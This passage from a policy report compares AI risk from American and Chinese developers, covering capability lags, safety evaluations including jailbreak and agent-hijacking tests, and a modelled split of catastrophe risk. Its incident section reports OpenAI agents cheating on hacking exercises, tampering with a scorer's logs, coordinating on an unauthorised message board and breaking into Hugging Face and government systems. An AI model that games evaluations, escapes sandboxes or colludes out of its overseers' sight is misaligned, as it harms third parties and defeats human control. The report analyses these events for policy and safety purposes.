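Some sources measure the gap between American and Chinese models in percentages instead of months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March and concluded that the gap had effectively closed. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months.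 Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Leading models score around 150 on that index, so a four-month lag is a gap of only about 5 percent.

The latest forecast is Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, written at the end of November. Ahmed suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind US models because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

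All of these comparisons use released models, but a company's most capable system is often unreleased. The model behind this year's most serious incident was an internal OpenAI prototype. A government that wants to know when the danger will arrive would need to know the gap between the models each side's laboratories run privately, and neither side publishes that.

### Safety practice

A ministry can use a rival's lag to estimate how dangerous the rival's models could be, but the rival's precautions determine how much of that danger remains. The two main comparisons of precautions from 2026 both rate the leading American companies above the Chinese ones, but they measure different things, and neither measures the chance of losing control.

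CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping someone do harm. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests it was given, even when the testers used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals). But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models.

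GLM-5.2 did well against one kind of attack, agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent carries out the attacker's task instead of its user's. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI generated new attacks automatically, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other models with downloadable weights, but not for as long as the American closed models.

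In these tests, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models with the extra filters that their companies add to the public service. Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test, may have filters too. The comparison is still fair for misuse, because anyone who wants to misuse GLM-5.2 can download it as CAISI did. The results probably understate the danger, since a user who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. The biology test scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, so a model that gave long, useless answers would have looked as unsafe as one that gave correct instructions.

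The assessment of Kimi K3 is harder to dismiss as American bias because UK AISI conducted it jointly with CAISI. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps of the attack on the simulated network. The testers note that the network had no active defenders, so the result shows that the model can attack small, weakly protected companies when directed to.

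The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies instead of models. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+). According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came fourth, followed by two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The American company xAI came seventh, ahead of China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, and all three got an F.

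The differences between countries are less consistent in individual areas. In risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave each of the three leading American companies a C+ and all three Chinese companies an F. For harms AI is already causing, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, above Meta's D- and xAI's F. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D. All the other companies failed, including Meta and xAI.

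That last area is the most relevant to catastrophe, and the panel rated even the best companies very poorly on it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. If the leading American companies' plans would probably fail, it may make little difference to the risk that they are better than the Chinese companies' plans.

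The index also depends on what companies publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public documents, supplemented by a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not complete it, and a company that took precautions without describing them in public would score badly. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The institute says that these three companies' ratings mostly reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own initiatives. Some panel members would count that as a weakness, but a finance ministry in Washington should want to know whether the regulations work, which the grades don't measure.

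The nine companies also don't include Moonshot AI, which makes the best Chinese model, or most of the dozens of Chinese developers that Gul counts. A laboratory with fewer staff and less public attention than Alibaba might be much less careful.

Neither comparison measures how many times more dangerous a Chinese model is than an American one of equal ability. The grades are ordinal, so twice the score does not mean half the risk. The two studies support a risk multiplier somewhat above one for Chinese developers, larger for misuse than for loss of control, because safeguards and downloadable weights directly affect misuse.

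### The incidents of 2026

The most direct evidence of danger comes from past incidents, and the worst known one of 2026 is American. In July OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking exercises, each in its own sandbox that should have kept it away from other computers. In a summary of the independent investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise. They then worked together for days to trick the program that scored them, and tried to tamper with its logs. About 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July using an unauthorised message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes how they also broke into Hugging Face, a company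 that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The independent account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another safety group. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, a short time for examining 70,000 messages. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

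People eventually stopped these agents, so the attack was not a full loss of control. It is still evidence about how one might begin, because the agents cooperated to commit a crime that nobody had asked for in pursuit of a trivial goal. One of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Parrack lists several later cases from the summer, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal and a New South Wales government parks app. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. The Decoder adds that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens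 of incidents across all the major AI companies.

American companies dominate this list, possibly because they are more reckless, their systems are more capable, or they admit more.

Capability explains part of the difference between American and Chinese developers. In the joint test, the best American models gained full control in about half of the exercises with software flaws, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 did so in none. In July, a Chinese agent with the same tendency to cheat would have been less likely to escape its sandbox and get into another company's systems. American companies also have far more chips, so they run more agents, and a rare failure is more likely to happen at least once.

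Openness also explains part of this. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded the three leading American companies between B- and B+ for sharing information, and the Chinese companies D or D-. OpenAI let outside investigators in and published its own report. Some of the victims may have learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI told them. If it had kept quiet, the public might know about little beyond the attack on Hugging Face, which was large enough that Hugging Face would have noticed it.

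Recklessness is the hardest to judge. OpenAI ranked first in only one area of the safety index, risk assessment, and the evidence for that grade stopped a month before the attack. Either the index misses whatever went wrong at OpenAI, or a company can be comparatively careful and still lose control of a frontier system. Among US companies, the two with the best-known incidents also have the two highest grades, a pattern that fits capability and openness better than recklessness.

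The lack of Chinese cases proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose American companies run nine times as many agents as Chinese ones and are three times as likely to disclose a failure, but Chinese agents misbehave twice as often. The public record would still contain 13.5 American incidents for every Chinese one, and ten recorded incidents in a row would all be American about half of the time. (This treats incidents as independent, which overstates how much evidence they provide, since one company's agents caused most of them.) The lack of Chinese cases should therefore not reassure officials in Washington that Chinese agents are safe or convince those in Beijing that American companies are worse.

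### Putting the evidence together

The probabilities of catastrophe that safety budgets usually rely on do not show how much of the risk starts in each country. Ord's 10 percent per century, which Shulman and Thornley use, is a single figure for the whole world, and Gan's simulation produces a split only from assumed inputs. A finance ministry that wants a breakdown can still make a rough estimate from the lag and the difference in care.

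Suppose the hazard from the best models doubles every six months as they become more capable. The doubling time is invented, since nobody has measured it. If followers are as careful as the leader, a developer eight months behind runs systems about 40 percent as dangerous as the leader's, and one four months behind runs systems about 63 percent as dangerous. If a follower is less careful, its hazard goes up in proportion. The table gives the Chinese share of the two countries' combined hazard.

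| Chinese lag | Equally careful | Twice as dangerous at equal ability | Three times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 28% | 44% | 54% |
| 4 months | 39% | 56% | 65% |

With an eight-month lag, Chinese developers would have to be about two and a half times as dangerous as American ones at the same level of ability to create half of the hazard. With a four-month lag, they would have to be 1.6 times as dangerous. If the danger doubled only once a year, an eight-month lag would give the figures in the lower row.

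The table treats each country as one developer, so it leaves out compute. If hazard also grows with the number of copies a country runs, the American share goes up, perhaps by a lot at a compute ratio of 9 to 1. But China has more companies near the frontier, and models with downloadable weights can do harm anywhere for years after their release, both of which would raise the Chinese share. Nobody knows how large these corrections are. A Chinese share between a quarter and a half seems most defensible, with the lower end more likely for loss of control and the upper end for misuse.

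### The split seen from different capitals

In the case of an eight-month lag and equal care, and leaving other countries aside, American developers create 72 percent of the hazard and Chinese developers 28 percent. If the total risk is 2 percent, an American programme that removes a tenth of the American hazard lowers the total risk by 0.14 percentage points. A Chinese programme that removes a tenth of the Chinese hazard lowers it by 0.06 points.

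Most of the present risk to Americans therefore comes from companies that Congress can regulate. Much of the American argument about AI starts instead from China. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 depend on whether the United States defends its lead in compute, and the company expects safety talks with China to go best if the lead holds. The main fear there is domination by a rival, which should be counted separately from the risk to lives. An official can see China as the greater threat to American power and still believe that American developers put more American lives at risk.

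For Chinese citizens, by contrast, most of the risk comes from companies in California that Beijing cannot inspect, so even perfect safety at home would remove little more than a quarter of the danger. Americans often imagine that they are in this position themselves. A Chinese programme is still worthwhile, because China has about 1.4 billion people. If a catastrophe would kill everybody, cutting the risk by 0.06 percentage points saves roughly 800,000 Chinese lives on average, while the larger American cut saves about 475,000 American ones.

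Beijing gains one advantage from being behind: Chinese companies reach each level of ability after American ones, so an accident like the one at Hugging Face gives Chinese regulators a few months' notice of what their own developers' systems may soon do. China's view of its share of the risk also depends on which measurement of the gap its officials believe. An official who accepts that the gap is close to zero should also accept that Chinese developers create about half of the hazard, or more if they are less careful than the Americans, and cannot consistently treat the danger as American.

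For a country with no frontier developer, all of the risk comes from abroad, however the domestic share is defined, and safety regulation of its own companies won't change that. In Australia, for example, American AI agents got into a federal health portal and a state government's app. France's Mistral came last in the safety index, but it is far enough from the frontier that its hazard is probably small. Europe 2031 forecasts that all of Europe will have only about 5 percent of the world's compute in 2031.

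The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever builds human-level AI first will win. The criticism is easy to understand in a country outside the race, whose citizens bear the risk from both competitors and would share little of the prize. Such a country can still make its own networks harder to break into, as Australia now has reason to do. Beyond that, it has to spend its money on influencing foreign developers. The 72 to 28 split is a reason to start with American ones, because removing a tenth of the American hazard would reduce the total about two and a half times as much as removing a tenth of the Chinese hazard. American companies may also be easier to influence, because they publish more and have let outsiders investigate their failures. But some of the best chances may be in testing models that anyone can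 download, which a small country can do without asking either government for permission.

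## A two-country model that divides the risk

American developers may create 72 percent of this month's hazard but a very different share of the total risk. That share depends on how fast each country advances, how much safety research it does along the way and when the danger ends. Texas A&M University economist Gan combines these factors in a model of a leading country and a follower in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the November 2026 paper that also supplies the incidence formula.

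The numbers in this model are illustrative, not estimates. The most important one, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when a country develops AI at full speed, comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026. The paper gives the figure "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment will be. The useful results are the ones that hold when this probability changes.

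### How one country creates danger

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

Computing power drives everything else, and it doubles every six months. At full speed, 50 percent of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Capability then rises at the speed

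$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{xK}$$

where K is the country's total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive an AI of capability F is as a researcher. Because of the square root, four times the research computing power only doubles the speed. But φ rises tenfold over the period, since better AI does better AI research, and by the end research runs 28 times as fast as at the start. The whole period takes 18 months. The first half of the capability range takes about 15 of them and the second half about three.

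Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers the hazard of every later model. At the usual 5 percent share of computing power, a month of safety research lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent, and a year lowers it by about 64 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn from studying the systems they already run. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5 to 25 percent therefore makes safety knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast, and devoting every chip to safety would make it grow 2.7 times as fast.

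The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\right]e^{-S}$$

The term h(F) is what Gan calls state hazard, the hazard of having a dangerous model. Each month that people run such a model is another month in which it could act against its developers' intentions. The term with k(F) is step hazard, the hazard of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, so taking the same step more slowly doesn't reduce it. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards.

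Whether a country gains by slowing down depends on how much its safety research achieves. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper about a single country, Gan (2026) considers the extreme case in which safety research achieves nothing. In that case, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because it only prolongs the country's exposure to the risk.

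Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan derives a figure from a guess by the AI Futures Project. It guesses that the 75 percent would fall to about 40 percent if independent assessors capped each company's risk. Gan assumes that this regime is equivalent to a year's pause at the start of the period, and chooses the productivity of safety research that makes the pause produce the same improvement.

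At full speed, the hazard starts at about half a percent a month and ends at a rate that would make a catastrophe 70 percent likely within a month. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, so how much a slowdown helps depends heavily on when it happens.

### Adding a follower

The follower begins six months behind and develops at full speed throughout. Its capability rises at the speed

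$$\dot F_B = a_B\, e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. The second is diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has observed this figure. The model derives it from a six-month lag and the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

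The six-month lag is in the middle of the range that CAISI measured for Chinese models this year. The assumption about care is harder to check. In the model, the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate and inherits none of the leader's. Its systems are still less than twice as dangerous, because it reaches each level of capability later and has had more months to learn. Running Gan's equations month by month shows that when the leader finishes, the same level of capability is about 1.4 times as dangerous in the follower's hands as it was in the leader's. That is a fairly mild assumption about Chinese developers, given the safety comparisons of 2026.

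The model may also understate the danger from the follower, because it leaves out misuse, including any harm people do years later with Chinese models they downloaded.

### When the danger stops

Gan runs the model under two assumptions about when the danger ends. Under the first-arrival assumption (Gan's "first-arrival closure"), the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the takeoff period. Under the both-finish assumption ("independent closure"), each country remains dangerous until it completes the period itself, so the follower still poses a risk after the leader has finished.

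There is some reason to think that a country's own danger could end when it finishes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper about competing companies, suggests that an AI that outperforms top experts and remains under human control can help to align its successors. But that would not make a laboratory in another country safer. To end the rival's danger as well, the leader would have to stop the rival's programme, defend against whatever it produces, or persuade it to accept help. Gan gives "a defensive intervention" as an example, and says that the end of the rival's danger is an assumption for which the model provides no support.

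### Who causes the first catastrophe

The table gives the probability of catastrophe under the first-arrival assumption and the incidence from each country's developers. All figures are percentages, and some rows are off by one percentage point because of rounding.

| What the leader does | Total | From the leader | From the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| Puts 25 percent of computing power into safety without slowing | 57 | 41 | 16 |
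| Takes the longest pause that keeps its lead, 12 months | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Puts 5 percent into capability research and 25 percent into safety | 41 | 11 | 31 |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 |

Readers can check the top two rows with a calculator. The leader's standalone risk of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard (H) of 1.39. According to the month-by-month calculation, the follower adds about 0.23 in the 18 months before the leader finishes. The total is a little over 1.61, which the formula 1 − e^(−H) converts to a risk of 80 percent.

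Now suppose the leader raises its safety share to 25 percent by diverting chips from serving customers, so it reaches every level of capability on the same date as before. By the last three months, when most of the hazard arrives, the extra safety knowledge has cut the leader's hazard to between 38 and 45 percent of what it would have been. Its cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.61, while the follower's stays at 0.23. The total is 0.84, which implies a 57 percent chance of catastrophe.

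This is the model's purest case of giving up resources for safety, because it causes no delay. Instead, customers' share of computing power drops from 45 to 25 percent. In Gan's single-country paper, the value of AI services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, so customers would lose about a quarter of that value while the policy lasted.

The extra safety work removes 26 points of risk from the leader's developers, but the total falls by only 23 because the follower's incidence rises from 13 to 16. The follower's cumulative hazard is still 0.23, but it is now less likely that a catastrophe has already happened when that hazard occurs. Most of the follower's hazard comes shortly before the leader finishes, when the leader's own systems are also most dangerous. In the race, there is on average a 58 percent chance that no catastrophe has happened by the time the follower's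 hazard occurs, and 58 percent of 0.23 is about 13 points. When the leader is safer, that chance rises to about 70 percent, which gives 16 points.

In the race, the leader's removal share is 60 points, because the follower alone would still pose a 20 percent risk. The follower's removal share is only 5 points. Making the follower safer reduces risk more once the leader has made itself safer. If the leader puts a quarter of its chips into safety, its standalone risk falls to about 46 percent, and making the follower perfectly safe would then cut total risk by 11 points instead of 5.

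The pause gives the lowest total in the table. For a year the leader stops capability research and moves that computing power into safety, so its safety knowledge grows 2.2 times as fast as usual. By the end of the year it knows enough to cut its later hazard by almost nine tenths. It then restarts with four times as much computing power as before, so it completes the period at about month 23, only five months later than it would have without the pause. The follower's incidence also falls, from 13 to 10, because it has little new to learn from the leader during the pause. But the two countries are level when the leader restarts. A government that fears domination by its rival would see losing the lead as a serious harm, which these percentages don't include.

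Holding capability research to 5 percent of computing power lengthens the leader's takeoff period to about 33 months. Compared with extra safety work alone, this slowdown lowers the leader's incidence by another 30 percentage points and raises the follower's by 15. The follower's increase offsets about half of the leader's reduction, but the total still falls from 57 to 41 percent.

### Why some domestic rules raise the total

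A monthly risk ceiling limits how much hazard a country's developers may create. When they reach the limit, they have to slow down and move computing power into safety research until their next advance fits under it. The ceiling lowers the leader's standalone risk from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower racing, it raises the worldwide total from 80 to 97 percent.

This happens because the ceiling doesn't slow the leader at first. In the calibration of Gan's single-country paper, hazard at full speed stays under the limit for the first 13 months, so the leader goes as fast as it can. After that, the limit slows it at high levels of capability, and it finishes about a year late. The follower, which has learned from a fast leader for 13 months and has no ceiling of its own, gets close to the leader at the most dangerous levels with less safety knowledge. It stays there until the leader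 completes the period. Calculated from the totals, the follower's standalone risk rises from 20 percent in the race to roughly 90 percent under the ceiling, which far outweighs the 10 points the ceiling takes off the leader's own risk.

A rule that lets developers do AI research only with models that have reached a certain age has a similar effect. The rule slows the leader most late in the period, when its models are improving fastest. The leader's standalone risk falls from 75 to 68 percent, but the worldwide total rises to 87 percent.

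Restricting capability research to 5 percent delays the leader by 15 months, longer than the ceiling does, but the total risk is 41 percent instead of 97. The higher safety share explains part of the difference. The rest comes from spreading the delay over the whole period, so both countries spend much of the extra time at low levels of capability, where little can go wrong.

The AI Futures Project, whose example supplies the 75 percent, argues for the opposite timing. It objects to fixed computing shares because most of the extra time they provide comes at low capability, whereas "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion". By then AI systems are smarter and can do much more of the safety research themselves. Gan excludes this effect by assuming that a month of safety research is worth the same at every level of capability.

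Gan's single-country paper tests what happens without that assumption. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what developers learn early stops being useful, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month 9. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, a risk ceiling's effect on one country's own risk ranges from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. A pause that moves research computing power into safety lowers the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 points.

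So the exact ranking of the rules is fragile. The finding that a ceiling can backfire is more robust, because it requires only a rival that learns from the leader, keeps going when the leader slows and takes less care. The AI Futures Project partly allows for this. It would set the limit at whatever the United States can achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and would relax it if China sped up. It also concedes that more time at low capability might be better if competitors can easily steal or distil American models. A government that wrote a fixed ceiling into law, with no provision for relaxing it if a rival sped up, would be adopting the version that fails in the model.

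### If both countries have to finish

Assuming both countries finish, the race carries a 99 percent risk. The risk is still 99 percent if the leader puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety without slowing.

The follower causes this by itself. When the leader finishes at month 18, the follower has covered only about a third of the capability range, and the dangerous stretch is still ahead of it. The leader crossed that stretch in under five months, but the follower needs more than nine because diffusion fades as it approaches a leader that has stopped advancing, and it must rely on its own slower research. Spending that long at high capability with weak safety knowledge brings the follower's cumulative hazard to about 3.8, compared with 1.39 for the leader. Its standalone risk is about 98 percent.

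Gan doesn't publish the split between countries for this case, but subtracting the leader's incidence from the total gives the follower's. The leader's incidence doesn't change between the two assumptions because, in each of these scenarios, the leader finishes first and everything up to that date is the same.

| What the leader does | Total | From the leader | From the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
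| Races at full speed | 99 | 67 | 32 |
| Puts 25 percent of computing power into safety without slowing | 99 | 41 | 58 |
| Takes the longest pause that keeps its lead, 12 months | 94 | 19 | 75 |
| Puts 5 percent into capability research and 25 percent into safety | 86 | 11 | 75 |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 99 | 49 | 50 |

The extra safety work has moved 26 points of risk from the leader's developers to the follower's and barely changed the total. The leader's removal share is less than 2 points, because even if its own developers were perfectly safe, the 98 percent risk from the follower would remain.

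The safety programme uses the same chips in both cases and takes 0.77 off the leader's cumulative hazard, which multiplies the world's chance of getting through by about 2.2. Under the first-arrival assumption, that chance rises 23 percentage points, from 20 to 43 percent. Under the both-finish assumption, it rises only 0.7 of a point, from about 0.6 to 1.3 percent, because the follower has already made survival very unlikely. Whether the money was wasted therefore depends largely on whether the rival's danger continues after the leader has finished.

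A ministry doesn't have to be certain that the first arrival ends the danger everywhere. If it thinks the chance is even, the programme lowers the risk by about 12 points on average, and if it thinks the chance is one in five, by about 5. Even a fall of 0.7 of a point would save more than two million American lives on average if a catastrophe would kill everybody. The programme could therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be a poor choice if the same effort could make the rival safer.

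Under the both-finish assumption, slowing down reduces the risk more than devoting extra computing power to safety. The lowest total risk Gan reports for a follower that stays careless is 67 percent. To reach it, the leader cuts capability research to 0.85 percent of its computing power, the smallest share that keeps it ahead, and puts 25 percent into safety. The takeoff period then lasts about 47 months, which gives the follower less to copy and more time to build its own safety knowledge. By the end, the leader has given up practically all of its lead. The year-long pause is by far the best policy in the table under the first-arrival assumption, but it leaves the risk at 94 percent if both countries finish.

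### What survives at lower levels of risk

Many people who worry about AI would think the worked example's 75 percent is too high. Gan's single-country paper cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers range from 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different periods and somewhat different events.

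Gan's paper on competing companies assumes a lower full-speed risk of 25 percent and cuts the regulated risk from 40 to 10 percent. These changes reduce cumulative hazard by about the same proportion everywhere and don't affect the productivity of safety research. Gan reports that a race between two countries then carries a 28 percent risk instead of 80 percent. Multiplying the cumulative hazards by the same factor reproduces that figure and also shows how the value of the extra safety computing power changes.

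| Leader's standalone risk at full speed | Total if the first arrival ends the danger | Total if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 80 falls to 57 | 99.4 falls to 98.7 |
| 25 percent | 28 falls to 16 | 66 falls to 60 |
| 10 percent | 12 falls to 6 | 32 falls to 28 |

At a 75 percent risk, assuming both countries finish cuts the programme's value by about 97 percent. At 25 percent it cuts the value by about half, and at 10 percent by only about a quarter. The claim that domestic safety spending achieves nothing against a reckless rival depends on the rival being almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the danger from each country is a few percent, domestic safety work should save nearly as much under either assumption.

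Under the first-arrival assumption, domestic safety work still helps after the change, and a related exercise also finds a benefit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single country that shifts computing power from its customers to safety work, within a limit on how much service they lose, and uses more of it early. The country's risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent at the lower starting point.

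The ceiling also still backfires, provided it is lowered in step with the hazard. At the 25 percent level, the lowered ceiling would raise the worldwide risk from 28 to roughly 50 percent. A ceiling left at its old height would rarely hold the leader back, and Gan does not study that case. The rise in the follower's incidence when only the leader becomes safer nearly disappears, shrinking from 3 points to about a fifth of a point.

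The speed of AI progress is as uncertain as the danger. Gan also runs the model with a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18. The race then carries an 87 percent risk under the first-arrival assumption, and the leader's best pause reduces it to 49 percent, compared with 29 percent for the 18-month takeoff. A 36-month takeoff is slower than the AI Futures Project's median estimates of 9 to 18 months, though its forecasts also give a one in ten chance that takeoff will last at least several years.

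## The argument that domestic safety spending is wasted

If a reckless rival is going to cause a catastrophe anyway, paying for safety at home may seem pointless. Gan's model lends the worry some support, since the leader's extra safety work barely changes the total risk when both countries have to finish. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe that starts in the rival country kills the home country's citizens just as one that starts at home does.
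2. The rival will build advanced AI whatever the home country does.
3. The danger from the rival's developers does not depend on what the home country spends on safety.
4. Therefore safety spending at home does very little for the home country's citizens.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises. Even if all of them are true, domestic safety spending loses most of its value only when the rival is very likely to cause a catastrophe.

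### Who argues this way

The premises became common in Washington in September 2026, after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Two days earlier, according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026), Johnson said on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI. This goes further than opposing a pause, because regulation includes safety testing.

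President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Leavy (2026) called slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage" in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd. Leavy thinks a country can win either by owning the downloadable model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both.

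Some critics of the race accept the premise that China will carry on regardless. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it, but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Chinese commentators make the same assumption about Americans. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, who predicts that "No company will actually slow down" and thinks each one wants the others to.

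These people object to losing time, or to rules that might cause delays, but none of them calls safety research a waste of money. The waste argument applies their premises to money as well, which is a large step because a company can pay for more testing without falling months behind. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the race can become safer without becoming slower, and that the United States has an interest in making it safer even if it doesn't trust China, share frontier models with it or slow down.

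### What a cut in home risk is worth

Suppose home developers have a standalone risk h of causing a catastrophe and the rival's developers have a standalone risk r. If the two are independent, citizens get through safely with probability (1 − h)(1 − r). A safety programme that lowers h by a small amount Δh therefore lowers the total risk by

$$\Delta P = \Delta h\,(1 - r)$$

Preventing a catastrophe at home saves people only if the rival doesn't cause one, so the value of domestic safety spending is proportional to the chance that the rival doesn't. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the spending keeps 90 percent of the value it would have if the rival posed no risk.

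Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and each life is valued at $10 million. If the rival poses no danger, a programme that cuts the risk from domestic developers by 0.1 percentage points saves 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the programme is worth $1.7 trillion. At 90 percent, it is worth $0.34 trillion.

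If the programme costs $400 billion, the price that Shulman and Thornley put on their whole package against global catastrophes, it breaks even when 1 − r equals 0.4 divided by 3.4, or about 12 percent. The money would therefore be wasted only if the rival's risk exceeded about 88 percent. The same calculation applies to China with the roles reversed. China has about four times as many people, so a Chinese ministry that valued each life at a quarter of the American figure would get almost the same results.

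The 88 percent break-even figure depends on the cost of safety as well as on the rival. If the package's AI measures, which cost at most $10 billion, cut home risk by only 0.01 percentage points, they would still break even at a rival risk of 97 percent. More pessimistic inputs lower the figure. With Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so a $400 billion programme would cost more than its benefits are worth at any rival risk above 38 percent.

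Most published estimates of the total danger are well below that lower threshold. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave human extinction or a similarly bad outcome an average probability of 15 to 20 percent. Those answers cover AI from every country, so the risk from any one rival must be smaller. Even if the risk from a rival were 20 percent, the 0.1-point cut would still be worth $2.7 trillion.

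This makes the waste argument awkward for many of the people who might use it. According to Superville and Tang, Trump said that those warning about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen". If catastrophes are that unlikely, Chinese developers are unlikely to cause one, and r is close to zero. Someone who holds this view can still oppose safety spending by arguing that there is little risk at home to remove, but can't also say that China makes the spending pointless. The argument works best for people who think an unrestrained rival will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, and those people usually call for more safety work.

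### Years gained before a later catastrophe

The figures above assign no value to preventing a home catastrophe if the rival causes one later, but someone who dies in five years instead of this year gains five years of life. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) treats the average American as a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, and reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million when only 30 years remain. By the same rule, each extra year is worth $250,000, so five years are worth $1.25 million, an eighth of the full value.

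The table gives the value of the 0.1-point cut, in trillions of dollars, depending on how long after the prevented home catastrophe the rival's would occur.

| Rival's risk | No time gained | One year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 10 percent | 3.06 | 3.07 | 3.10 |
| 50 percent | 1.70 | 1.74 | 1.91 |
| 90 percent | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 98 percent | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

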